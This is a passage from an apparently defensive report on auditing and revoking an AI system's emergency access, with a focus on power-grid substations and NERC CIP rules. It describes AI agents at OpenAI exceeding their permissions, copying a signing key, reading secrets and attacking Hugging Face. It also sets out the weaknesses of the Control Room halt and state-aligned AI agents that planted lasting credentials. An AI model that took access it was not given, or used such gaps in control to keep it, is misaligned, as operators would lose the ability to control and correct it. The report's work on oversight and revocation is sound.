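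OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings, but the report does not list which ones. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, also spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is about why and how the agents acted. It covers a period ending on July 13, so it provides no independent check on the reuse of the signing key, the removals on July 20 or the late checkpoint. The Indian Express article *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited its scope.

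Hugging Face's evidence is more independent of OpenAI, and the two accounts agree on the main events, but this evidence also has limits. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Hugging Face, 2026), as quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers only the about 17,600 actions that investigators could recover, partly from logs on a machine the agents had used. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) makes a similar point about Hugging Face's reassuring findings. Hugging Face found no changes to its databases from the machines it examined, which is a narrower claim than saying that no changes occurred.

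The model was also unusual. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. OpenAI also ran the test without the safeguards that its customers' models have. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software of its ordinary products. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often an AI system at a power company would take access that nobody gave it.

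The incident is better evidence about the clean-up. A readable signing key and an incomplete list of running models are ordinary mistakes that don't depend on how capable the intruder is. But a more capable agent is more likely to find what people have overlooked, and these agents did so within days.

### Why a 35-second halt is not revocation

After the incident, OpenAI built a faster way to stop its models, called Control Room. The system gives each research job an identifier. Before a model produces anything for a job, the software running the model checks whether Control Room still permits that job. OpenAI says in its November post on frontier risk that a research job's model output ends at most 35 seconds after a stop order.

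Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the delay comes from stored copies of earlier approvals, which the software uses because it handles so many requests. A gateway that keeps its own copy of a permission has the same weakness, but this software's copies last for seconds. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests. The check does not depend on the job's code, which researchers change often and may get wrong.

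That code keeps running after the halt, as ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes. It can no longer get output from the model, but if the model has already written and started a script, the script can continue with whatever tokens and connections it has. Control Room withdraws only the job's permission to use a model. The accounts, keys and scheduled tasks the job has acquired are on other systems, which Control Room does not control.

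A halt on July 13 could have stopped the agents that had just copied the signing key, but the key would have stayed in readable storage. The agents that found it on July 19 were working on a different job under a different identifier, so Control Room would not have stopped them. A halt on July 19 could have been much more useful, because the 956 secrets were not read until two hours and 40 minutes after the first alert. A stop order in that time might have prevented this.

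Someone still has to order a shutdown, and the 35 seconds OpenAI reportedly needs to stop an experiment would not include the time staff spend deciding. In September 2026, another OpenAI research model reached an outside chatbot from its training environment. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They ended it by hand two and a half hours later.

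Control Room also cannot stop jobs that don't use it. OpenAI continuously searches for models running outside the system, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Such a search might have found the July 29 checkpoint earlier. OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room and no figures on how often it has used the system, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out.

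If the power company's AI system were doing harm, a halt of this kind would be a sensible first step, because a halted model cannot plan new ways to keep its access while the auditors work. Otherwise, before halting the system, the auditors should disable any job that starts when it stops responding, such as one on a backup server that would take over the line tests.

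## Access left behind in other incidents and in company surveys

OpenAI and Hugging Face could each search their own servers. The search is harder when access runs through a supplier, because the supplier and its customer each see only part of what happened. In October 2026, attackers used a stolen credential belonging to ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service that backs up companies' email, files and chats. ConnectWise cancelled the credential within days, but it could not find out what the attackers had changed inside its customers' systems.

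### A supplier that could not see its customers' systems

ConnectWise sells mostly to outside IT firms, each of which may look after dozens or hundreds of clients, according to Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026). An administrator at each client gave the backup program broad permissions in the client's tenant, its separate area of Microsoft 365. The program could then read and write data there without anyone logging in. A single credential worked in every tenant that had granted these permissions.

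The security company Huntress saw somebody use the credential on October 15 between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC, moving to another tenant every few seconds. According to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026), Microsoft attributes the attack to a group aligned with the Chinese state, which used a set of AI agents called ARTEX to automate its work. In one tenant, a few hours before the main sweep, attackers used a second ConnectWise program to gain full administrator rights. Within about five minutes, they added new credentials to two other programs that the client trusted, one of which belonged to Huntress. These credentials were valid until 2028 and would have kept working even without ConnectWise.

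ConnectWise's *Latest Advisories* (2026) dates the company's discovery of the problem to October 14. ConnectWise disabled seven program identities at 07:00 UTC on October 17, almost two days after the sweep ended, and revoked the certificates behind the affected connections. Access tokens that Microsoft had already issued could still work until they expired. ConnectWise mentioned this in a notice at 01:00 on October 18, but not in the one it published eight hours earlier.

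The later notice also warned that disabling the connections would not undo changes inside a tenant, such as the credentials valid until 2028. Huntress has since found and removed a rogue credential in one tenant, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026). It could do this because it was monitoring that tenant. ConnectWise had no access to its customers' logs and told them not to be reassured by its failure to find anything. It reported no successful attacker activity after 05:00 on October 17 "in the environments we monitor", and added that every affected tenant still needed its own review.

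If an outside vendor supplies the power company's AI system, the vendor can promise little more than to disable the system's login, because it may have no record of the account the system created on the company's own server.

### What each customer had to check

Several of the eight steps in ConnectWise's guide for customers concern access that an ordinary list of accounts would miss. A supplier's program has a master record, which the supplier keeps, and a local record in each customer's tenant. Attackers can add a credential to the local record, but the screen where administrators normally inspect credentials may not show the supplier's programs. ConnectWise therefore advises having an authorized responder query the local record directly. The responder also needs the change log, because a credential's validity dates do not prove when somebody added it.

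Customers also had to look for rules, including hidden ones, that forward email to an outside address. Such a rule needs no login, so it would keep forwarding messages after the customer had revoked every credential in the tenant. The power company should check for these rules too if its AI system could change mailbox settings during the storm.

Some changes were hard to classify even after they were found. Huntress saw other ConnectWise programs give themselves administrator roles in roughly 50 organizations. The software signature matched that of ConnectWise's own programs, which suggests routine automation, but Help Net Security notes that the company had not confirmed this. An auditor who compared these tenants with an older backup would have flagged every new role. Neither ConnectWise nor its customers could settle the question alone, because ConnectWise was best placed to know what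 its automation normally did and the customers had the logs from their tenants.

The logs were also expiring. Microsoft's login service normally keeps sign-in and change records for seven days on its free plan and 30 days on its paid ones, and upgrading later does not restore old records. Records of the October 15 sweep would have expired around October 22 for some customers and November 14 for others. ConnectWise began restoring the service on October 28. A customer on the free plan who waited until then to investigate would have found no record of the sweep, but a credential planted during it could have remained valid for more than another year.

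The FBI advises organizations to preserve logs before revoking unauthorized credentials, but not to let this delay urgent containment, according to Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026). ConnectWise and Huntress suggested disabling the affected programs without deleting them, which blocks new logins but keeps the settings as evidence.

ConnectWise asked resellers and distributors to pass this guidance on to whoever administered each tenant. A client whose IT firm overlooked the message might not have known there was anything to check.

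### Attempts, logins and planted credentials

The most widely reported figure, more than 2,250 tenants, is a count of attempts. The FBI used it in a November 13 notice, but press reports of the notice differ on what was counted. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) describes access to that many tenants, while NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) describes attempted sign-ins. The second version matches Microsoft's wording, as The Vanguard USA quotes it. Microsoft also said that most of the group's targeting had failed.

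Huntress published smaller numbers, which Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* and ITPro's *ConnectWise breach* report.

| Tenants | What the number counts | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2,250 | Attackers tried to sign in | Microsoft |
| Almost 1,000 | Sign-in activity came from the attackers' address | Huntress |
| More than 300 | That activity included a successful sign-in | Huntress |
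| 162 | Huntress had confirmed an unauthorized sign-in by October 16 | Huntress |
| 2 | Attackers gained administrator rights and planted new credentials | Huntress |

Only the last row is about access that could outlast the supplier's shutdown, and it covers only what Huntress had seen at the time. Microsoft also found changes to credentials and administrator roles in other tenants, but gave no total. The number of customers that still had a working planted credential after October 17 is therefore unknown. It could be well above two, because Huntress could see only some of the tenants, but far below 300, because a successful sign-in does not mean that the attackers changed anything.

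### The cost of cutting off a supplier

From October 17, Cloud Backup customers got no new backups and could not restore old ones. Both functions began to return 11 days later, and ConnectWise finished restoring the service on November 19. The power company would face a similar choice if its AI system and its human dispatchers used the same supplier's connection, which is a good reason to include suppliers in a revocation drill.

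ConnectWise built a new program instead of switching the old one back on, and every customer had to approve the new program's permissions from scratch. Microsoft's login service issues the program short-lived tokens through a trust relationship set up in advance. The program therefore needs no stored secret to connect to Microsoft 365, which leaves less for a thief to copy. Replacing the program does not remove credentials, roles or permissions that attackers added elsewhere in a customer's tenant, so an intruder could still have access even when the customer's backups are working.

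A smaller case followed within days. On November 19, Microsoft fixed a flaw in Azure API Management, a cloud service, that could have exposed credentials stored there. The fix did not cancel credentials that someone might already have copied. ConnectWise found no sign of misuse but decided to replace the API keys its partners used for billing and other automated work. It had new keys ready late on November 25. Partners then had to install them in every affected program or their automated work would stop.

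### Other thefts of stored credentials

Attackers had already targeted Commvault, another supplier that backs up Microsoft 365 data. CISA's *Advisory Update on Cyber Threat Activity Targeting Commvault’s SaaS Cloud Application (Metallic)* (2025) says they may have obtained secrets Commvault held for this service. These secrets gave access to the tenants of customers who had stored them with Commvault. ConnectWise could cancel one shared credential for everybody, but when a supplier holds a different secret for each customer, somebody has to replace them all, and any customer whose secret is missed remains exposed.

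In August 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chatbot that companies can connect to their customer records in Salesforce. The attackers used the tokens to copy data from several companies' Salesforce accounts. SC Media's *FBI advisory sheds light on recent Salesforce compromises* (2025) quotes a security executive who lists outreach logs and chat transcripts among the data the attackers could reach.

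Revoking the Drift tokens would stop further copying, but any passwords or API keys in the stolen records would still work, possibly on systems unrelated to Drift or Salesforce. People sometimes paste such secrets into chats and support requests. The chatbot's supplier could not replace them and might not know they existed, so each affected company would have to search its own copy of the records and rotate any secrets it found. The power company has to do the same if its AI system could read the outage team's messages during the storm, since the night shift may have sent passwords in them.

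Stolen sessions can also last a long time if nobody revokes them. In an intrusion by a group it calls Storm-2755, Microsoft saw automatic sign-ins about every 30 minutes, which kept the stolen sessions alive until responders revoked the tokens. When the attackers stopped signing in, the tokens became useless after around 30 days, so waiting for access to lapse would have worked only if they stopped. The regular sign-ins also left a pattern that auditors could find, at about 48 entries a day.

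### What companies report about their own agents

These incidents became public because something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often companies leave access behind. Surveys cover more ordinary cases. On September 29, Delinea (2026), which sells access-control software, published a survey of 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees in eight countries, all at organizations that use AI and have at least 500 staff. Among the IT and security leaders, 42% said their organizations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*. Some organizations revoked permissions on a schedule or left them until an audit, and others relied on employees to disconnect the tools.

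For a random sample of this size, the margin of error would be only about two percentage points. A bigger problem is that the figure counts organizations without a particular mechanism, rather than organizations with leftover access. Some organizations without the mechanism may remove access reliably by hand, while some that have it may still miss an account that an agent created for itself. The share with leftover access could therefore be higher or lower than 42%.

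In the same survey, only 36% of the IT leaders could always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data back to the person who had authorized it, and 76% of the other employees admitted they had bypassed the approval process for AI at some point. An auditor who lists granted access from approval records alone would probably miss much of it at such companies. When an agent exceeded its intended access, 55% of organizations took at least a day to notice, whereas the attackers in Huntress's example planted their credentials in about five minutes.

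An earlier survey by Delinea (2026), from March, helps explain why companies leave access in place. Of more than 2,000 IT decision-makers, 59% said they had no workable alternative to giving software accounts and AI agents permanent administrator-level access. Although 82% were confident they could find the software accounts with access to live systems, fewer than a third tested their search methods by checking the accounts' activity in real time.

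Finance leaders' confidence in their access controls was also unreliable. In October, Delinea (2026) reported on a survey of 1,000 senior finance leaders in the US and UK. It found that 95% were confident their access controls would satisfy an outside auditor, yet 26% had seen the same access problems recur in consecutive years. So at least 21% were confident despite recurring problems, or about four in five of those who had them. A head of security should not treat their own confidence that all the emergency access is gone as evidence that it is.

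### Agents that nobody uses

Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports that Arrakis Security examined thousands of AI agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the agents that were switched on had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days, but they still had their credentials and connections. Arrakis's chief executive says this happens because most companies make no particular person responsible for removing an agent.

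The 60-day figure overstates the number of abandoned agents, because some agents run only once a quarter. On any given day, about a third of agents with a regular quarterly schedule would have been idle for at least 60 days. None of them would have been idle for 180 days, so 44% is the better estimate. Even that figure may include agents that companies keep for rare events. An AI system that a power company uses only in major storms could be idle for a year and still be needed, so an auditor cannot decide from inactivity alone whether to remove its access.

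About a quarter of the dormant agents could be started from outside the company through an unsigned webhook. Without a signature, the receiving program cannot check who sent the message, so anyone who knows the address may be able to start the agent without a password. The agent then acts with its own stored credentials, so blocking outside accounts would not help. If Arrakis counts an agent as dormant after 60 days, these were roughly 19% of all switched-on agents.

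In the same study, 19% of agents used keys or tokens that never expired and were written directly into the agent's settings. Some agents could also pass a task to another agent, which ran under its own credentials and returned the result. An auditor might find that the first agent has no permission to read a database, even though it can get the data through the second.

Delinea and Arrakis both sell products that address the problems they describe, and each chose its own questions and thresholds. Arrakis studied only its own customers. Companies that buy a product for monitoring agents may have more forgotten agents than other companies, or fewer because they are more careful, so it is hard to tell how this skews the results.

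Leftover access was common among the companies in these samples, but neither firm studied what happens after an emergency. The rate could be higher then, because people grant emergency access in a hurry and keep poor records. It could also be lower, because a storm has an obvious end and somebody may have to sign a statement afterwards.

The power company could start by listing the emergency accounts from earlier storms and testing whether any still work. If it tested ten and none worked, the true share of working accounts could still plausibly be as high as 26%. To bring that limit below 5%, it would need to test about 60 and find none working. Even then, the result would cover only access that somebody had written down.

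## Incident-response practice for critical infrastructure

An administrator can usually disable an account on an office or cloud system remotely within minutes. The power company can remove much of the emergency access to its outage-management server this way, but not the access to the control computers at the two substations. Those computers are operational technology, where a mistake can black out a town or endanger a repair crew. The electricity industry has mandatory rules for withdrawing access, but most cover people who leave or change jobs.

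### Why substations are harder to clean up

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology Security* (SP 800-82 Rev. 3, 2023) compares operational technology with ordinary IT. Rebooting may be unacceptable because the equipment has to stay available, and operators may have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. Components often stay in service for 10 to 15 years, and some are at remote sites.

Rebuilding the control computer from clean sources provides the strongest evidence in an audit, but it may have to wait for the next planned outage. Until then, the company can disconnect the computer's remote link. The signed statement should describe this as a temporary measure, because reconnecting the link could restore any access that remains on the computer.

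Engineers often share one password for a whole group of devices. If the night shift gave the AI system that password, the devices' logs may not distinguish its commands from an engineer's. Changing the password is also slow if someone has to do it device by device. At 20 minutes each, 40 devices would take one engineer more than 13 hours, not counting travel between sites. Until the work was finished, some devices would accept only the old password and others only the new one, so repair crews would need a list of which devices use which.

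Older devices may also keep few records. Suppose a controller stores its last 500 events and records about 100 a day. It overwrites each event after about five days, so a head of security who checks the log a week after the storm will find nothing from those 36 hours. The company would then depend on records from the machines that relayed the connections.

Vendors' remote connections add to the work. *NERC CIP-003-9 What Now*, by ABS Group, a consultancy that advises on the grid standards, cites industry data from more than 1,000 organizations showing that vendors' remote access is widespread at smaller sites.

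Some equipment cannot meet every security requirement. In *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), FERC, the US energy regulator, approved new grid security standards that include several requirements that apply only "per system capability". If a company can show that a device is incapable of a required action, it may choose an equally effective alternative itself. FERC worried that nobody would see how companies used this exception, so it ordered the standards body to develop criteria and mandatory reporting. An auditor should ask for the alternative and test it, because a record that a device cannot enforce a rule does not show that the rule is enforced some other way.

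### Deadlines for removing a person's access

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards that FERC approves. The security standards' names begin with CIP, for critical infrastructure protection. Companies rate their control systems as high, medium or low impact by how much their misuse could harm the grid. Only systems at control centers can be high impact, so a substation's systems are medium or low.

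NERC's *CIP-004-7*, the current standard on personnel, sets five deadlines.

| What the company must remove or change | What starts the clock | Deadline | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access and unescorted physical access | A person's termination | 24 hours | High impact, and medium impact with outside network connections |
| Individual accounts and physical access that a person no longer needs | The company's decision, after a transfer, that the person no longer needs them | End of the next calendar day | The same |
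| Access to sensitive information about the systems | A person's termination | End of the next calendar day | The same |
| Remaining individual accounts | A person's termination | 30 calendar days | High impact only |
| Shared passwords that the person knows | A termination, or the same decision after a transfer | 30 calendar days, with an allowance for operating conditions | High impact only |

The 24-hour rule requires the company to remove the person's ability to connect, which the standard distinguishes from deleting every account. A company could disable a departing engineer's VPN login on the first day and close the accounts behind it weeks later. That order is sensible for a person who can reach the equipment only through the VPN, but disabling the login would not stop an AI system that runs inside the company's network and has another route to the same accounts.

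If the company documents that "extenuating operating circumstances" require more time, it may change a shared password up to 10 days after they end. For an engineer who leaves on January 3, the normal deadline is February 2. If the company documents an emergency that lasts until February 10, it has until February 20. A 36-hour storm that ended on January 5 would give it no extra time, because 10 days later is January 15, which is before the normal deadline.

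The last two rows do not apply to substations, because no substation system is high impact. CIP-004 therefore sets no deadline for changing a substation's shared password, even if a departing engineer knows it. The standard relies instead on removing the engineer's remote and physical access within a day.

For the 24-hour and transfer rules, CIP-004's examples of evidence pair a dated sign-off with "logs or other demonstration" that the person no longer has access. For accounts and shared passwords, its examples are mostly workflow records and sign-off forms. A form is weaker evidence, because an engineer can sign it after changing a password on only 39 of 40 devices. The company normally has to keep its evidence for three calendar years.

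### Whether the deadlines apply to an AI system

Every deadline in the table refers to an individual. NERC's glossary defines interactive remote access, the kind covered by the 24-hour rule, as access that a person initiates, and it excludes communication between systems. On a plain reading, the end of the storm triggers none of the five deadlines for the AI system, because nobody has left the company or changed jobs.

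CIP-004 normally requires a company to authorize electronic access based on need, but it waives this requirement in "CIP Exceptional Circumstances", which NERC defines to include natural disasters. The night shift could therefore grant access without the usual approval. The standard does not require the company to withdraw that access within a set time after the emergency. Only the allowance for shared passwords sets a deadline based on when an emergency ends, and it applies only after a person leaves or transfers.

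Treating the AI system's access as belonging to the engineer who directs it would close only part of the gap. The deadlines would then apply if that engineer left, but the engineer will probably still be at work a week after the storm, so the AI system's access could continue.

Two periodic reviews might find the access later. In one, the company must check every calendar quarter that individuals with active access have authorization records. A company could comply by checking on January 1 and then on June 30, so an unapproved grant made on January 2 could go unnoticed for almost six months. The requirement also refers to individuals, so it may not cover an AI system's account, though a company that compares complete lists of accounts would probably notice it.

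The other review requires the company to verify, at least once every 15 calendar months, that all user accounts and their privileges are correct and necessary. This wording appears to cover an account used by software, though the standard's example of evidence mentions "people assigned to each account". The review is useful as a last resort, but an emergency administrator account could last more than a year before anyone had to check whether it was still necessary.

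The next version, NERC's *CIP-004-8*, keeps the same deadlines and still ties them to an individual's departure or transfer. It adds coverage of shared computing equipment that runs several virtual machines, and Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) notes that the access rules will extend to the people who administer that equipment. CIP-004-8 takes over in 2028, but companies may adopt the new standards earlier, either six, 12 or 18 months after FERC's order took effect. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the effective date as May 26, 2026, so the first opportunity was in late November.

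Even without a better rule, the power company could write into its own procedures that the end of an emergency counts as a transfer for every account that received extra access. The AI system would return to its old job of reading measurements and drafting work orders, and staff would have until the end of the next calendar day to remove the extra access. A fixed end date in the original grant would help, because otherwise the deadline is set only when somebody decides that the access is no longer needed.

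One day may be too short for some sites. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard CIP-004-8* (2024) explains that the 24-hour rule does not apply to physical access at remote sites without a network connection, because changing the locks or card readers there may require a visit. For the AI system, the company could require staff to cut the remote link within a day and give them longer to change the passwords on site.

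### Vendors' remote connections

The rules on vendors do cover machines. In 2016, FERC ordered NERC to write a standard for logging and controlling remote sessions that vendors start. Alrich (2016), a blog post on the CIP standards, quotes FERC's requirement that the standard cover both user-initiated and "machine-to-machine" access. FERC was concerned that the existing controls applied only to people, so a machine might reach a grid computer without credentials, over an unencrypted connection.

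CIP-005-7, the current standard on network boundaries, requires methods for identifying and disabling active vendor sessions, whether a person or a system started them. This requirement applies to high-impact systems and to medium-impact systems with outside network connections. The standard also requires companies to be able to end vendor connections to the systems that control or monitor access, and to control whether the vendor can reconnect. NERC's draft *Implementation Guidance for Reliability Standard CIP-005-7* (2020) gives the example of a company that lets vendors reach its door-control system through the ordinary corporate remote access service. The company would need a documented way to identify those connections and a process for ending them after the vendor has logged in.

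Low-impact sites came under a similar rule on April 1, 2026, when NERC's *CIP-003-9* took effect. A company that allows vendors electronic remote access to these sites must have ways to determine when that access exists, disable it and detect malicious traffic. The standard's examples of disabling access range from closing an account or blocking a network port to unplugging an Ethernet cable or switching off the equipment. Unplugging a cable is crude, but it may be the quickest step that substation staff can check by sight.

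CIP-003-9 sets no deadline for identifying or disabling vendor access, although its drafters discussed "optimal time frames" for both (NERC, 2022). As evidence of compliance, a company can also submit a document that lists its methods for disabling access. A regulator could accept this as proof that the company knows how to disconnect a vendor, but it does not show that a particular vendor's access ended on a particular day. In March 2026, FERC approved a later version, CIP-003-11, which adds authentication of remote users (FERC, 2026).

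If a vendor runs the power company's AI system from outside, these rules require the company to be able to find and cut the vendor's connection. They don't apply if the company runs the system itself. An in-house AI system with emergency access can therefore fall outside both sets of rules, because those with deadlines apply to individuals and those for machines apply to vendors. The periodic review of accounts may be the main CIP requirement that covers any access the system keeps after the emergency. It would be safer to require companies to be able to list and disconnect every automated connection, whoever owns it.

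### Removing an intruder and restoring service

NIST's general guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61 Rev. 3, 2025), replaced an older one built around a four-stage cycle. The new guide follows NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a list of results that an organization should achieve. Responders contain an incident to limit its spread, and eradicate it by removing its cause and anything the intruder left behind. During recovery, they check that backups are sound before using them, then verify the restored systems and confirm that they are working normally. The organization declares recovery over when it has met its own criteria.

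The power company can include proof of revocation in its criteria for ending recovery. If its only criterion is that customers have power, recovery will end long before anyone has looked for leftover accounts. It could also require that someone has confirmed by testing that every emergency credential no longer works, and has examined every scheduled task. This would keep the incident open, with a named person in charge, until the audit is finished.

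SP 800-82 Rev. 3 applies the same framework to operational technology, where safety and the physical process affect each choice. A responder who finds a suspicious job on an office server can usually stop the server. On a control computer, stopping the wrong program might leave operators unable to see or control a breaker, so an engineer who knows the equipment has to approve the step. It is sometimes safer to isolate the computer from the network and leave it running until a planned outage.

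CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, distinguishes eradication from eviction in its *Eviction Strategies Tool*. Eradication focuses on removing technical traces, such as malware, while eviction is a coordinated effort to prevent an intruder from returning or retaliating. Deleting the account the AI system created would be eradication. Eviction would also require the company to work out how the system could get another account, perhaps through the contractor's agent or a password in a shared folder.

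CISA released the tool on July 30, 2025. A responder enters the intruder's techniques from ATT&CK, a public catalog of attack techniques, and the tool lists countermeasures drawn from a set of more than 100. Each entry gives the countermeasure's intended result, the preparation needed, the risks, the procedure and alternatives. ATT&CK includes the use of valid accounts and the creation of scheduled tasks, so the power company could enter both even though its AI system did not break in.

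Jermaine Roebuck, a CISA official quoted by MeriTalk, had seen organizations struggle with "the correct sequencing of actions" when evicting advanced intruders. The tool helps with the order within each step by putting the preparation before the procedure. But its review page groups entries by countermeasure or technique, so responders still have to work out when to carry out each step.

CISA's earlier guidance, issued in 2021 for networks affected by the SolarWinds intrusion, gives a clearer sequence of three phases. The attackers had spread through a supplier's software updates. Responders first find the intruder's activity and prepare the network, then remove the intruder and rebuild affected systems, and finally check that the eviction worked. CISA expected the second phase to require disconnecting the organization's network from the internet for three to five days. An office might manage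 this, but a power company would have to keep the grid running throughout.

The 2025 tool does not solve that problem. According to CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool User Guide*, it uses the part of ATT&CK that covers ordinary business computers, and techniques for industrial control systems may come in future releases. The power company can use the tool to plan the work on its outage-management server, but it needs its own engineers and the equipment makers to plan the work on the substations. For each step, they should also write down what happens to the physical equipment if the step fails halfway, which the tool does not supply.

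### Cutting every path at once or acting immediately

Responders who find one of an intruder's accounts must decide whether to close it immediately or wait until they can shut off all of the intruder's access at once. CISA and its partners in four other countries listed early credential resets among common mistakes in *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020). An intruder probably has several credentials and, after noticing a reset, can use the others to create more.

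The risk grows with the time between closing the first access path and closing the last. If one engineer needs 10 minutes to close each of 12 paths, the last closes 110 minutes after the first. The attackers in Huntress's example from the ConnectWise incident planted new credentials within about five minutes, so they could have done this many times in a gap that long. Twelve people each closing one path at the same time would shorten the gap to a few minutes or less, but an AI agent might react within seconds.

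Waiting also carries risk, because the intruder keeps its access while responders prepare. At OpenAI, agents read hundreds of secrets between the first alert on July 19 and the first shutdowns. On a power grid, the delay can also lead to physical harm. A switching order could energize a line that someone is repairing, and a more complete eviction two days later would not undo the injury.

Whether to act now or prepare first depends on the danger. Suppose that acting now leaves a 50% chance of missing a path, that 48 hours of preparation would cut this to 20%, and that a missed path always leads to one serious harmful action. The table gives the total chance of harm, including harm during the wait.

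| Chance of harm in each hour of waiting | Act now | Prepare for 48 hours, then cut everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50% | 37% |
| 1% | 50% | 51% |
| 2% | 50% | 70% |

At 1% an hour, the two choices are almost equal. Preparation is better below that level, and acting at once is better above it. No responder will know these numbers precisely, but the example shows why it would be a mistake to always prepare first or always act at once. Preparing first makes more sense for an intruder that has read a few files over several months than for one that has just sent a command to a breaker.

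Responders can often revoke accounts safely one at a time if they first block a few points that many access paths share. For example, if all remote traffic to a substation passes through one link, a technician can unplug it before engineers start revoking the accounts behind it. An outside intruder then can't use one account to restore another, because neither is reachable. The block has to cover every route, including the vendor's modem, and it will not stop a scheduled task that runs inside the substation.

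Isolating a substation also cuts it off from the control room, so the company may first need staff on site who can read the instruments and operate the breakers by hand. During a storm, those people may be two hours away. The company may then have to block only the AI system's address or account, which is less certain to shut the system out but lets the operators keep control.

The power company's ordinary case is easier than an intrusion because its AI system has shown no sign of trying to keep its access. The company can therefore follow the order of the audit and withdraw everything at the chosen deadline. If the system sends an unapproved switching order during the preparation, the company should immediately cut the system's access to the substations, even though the list of access is incomplete, and search for the rest afterwards.

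### Official guidance on AI systems

In December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which is voluntary, unlike the CIP standards. The guidance would restrict much of what the night shift did. The agencies recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI system, so that the system never needs a lasting connection into the network. They also advise operators to limit an AI system's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision. They say any new remote connection should be approved and pass through the machines the company already uses to separate its networks.

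A company that followed this advice would have less access to withdraw. If substation data flowed outward through a one-way link, the AI system could keep reading voltages after the storm without being able to send commands back. The night shift could still open a connection in a crisis, but it would be a visible exception with a known route, and removing it would return the network to a state engineers had already tested.

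The principles recommend recording an AI system's decisions under an identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines. This would solve the problem of the engineer's borrowed login, as long as the decisions are still recorded under that identity during an emergency. Operators should also keep an inventory of AI components and the components that depend on them. The list of dependent components is useful for revocation because the company can see from it what will stop working when the AI system's access ends.

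The advice on shutdown is mainly about keeping the plant running. Operators should be able to switch any process that uses AI back to conventional automation or manual control, and their incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI system. Contracts with vendors should specify when the operator can disable AI features. The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

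If only the AI system knows the repair schedule, the dispatchers will be reluctant to revoke its emergency access, which may then last for weeks. A company can test whether its dispatchers can manage without the system by having them work one shift without it each quarter. But the principles contain no step for confirming that an AI system's access is gone. An operator could bypass the system and run the substation by hand, yet leave all the system's credentials working.

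CISA (2026) and five partner agencies followed with *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on May 1, 2026. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the first security guidance specifically on AI agents from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to TechInformed, the agencies warn against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They advise organizations to start with low-risk tasks before giving an agent more autonomy. TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises* quotes their advice to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

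An emergency grant tends to give an AI system its most dangerous permissions for the first time during a crisis, when nobody has time to watch it. The company could instead prepare a limited emergency role in advance, test it, and practice removing it. The role might let the system draft switching orders for an operator to send, but not create accounts. If a storm required more than the role allowed, the list of extra permissions would at least be short.

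A company needs to be able to reverse both the changes an AI system makes and the access it gains. Engineers can restore a setting's old value, but they cannot take back a password that the system has read. Before granting access in an emergency, a supervisor could ask how the company would revoke it and confirm that this had worked. These questions are easy to answer for a temporary account on one server. When they are hard to answer, as with a password shared by 40 devices, the supervisor should look for another way to give the system what it needs.

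The best guide would be a public case in which an infrastructure operator gave an AI system emergency access and later verified that the access had been removed, but neither the CIP standards nor the December 2025 principles cite one. The principles use a fictional AI system that predicts when a generator will need maintenance, and the clean-ups at OpenAI, Hugging Face and ConnectWise followed intrusions, not emergency grants of access. An operator that had verified removal successfully might not publish the details, since they would also reveal the routes into its equipment. For now, the power company would have to learn from its own drills how long its substations take to reject an old credential.

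## Legal duties to withdraw access and the problem of proof

The power company's head of security may have to defend the signed statement before a judge, a regulator or an insurer. Any of them could ask when the AI system's permission ended, who had to remove its access, and who has to prove that the access is gone. These are separate legal questions, so the permission may have ended when the power came back, even if a password still worked a month later and no rule set a deadline for changing it.

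### When permission ends and when outsiders learn of it

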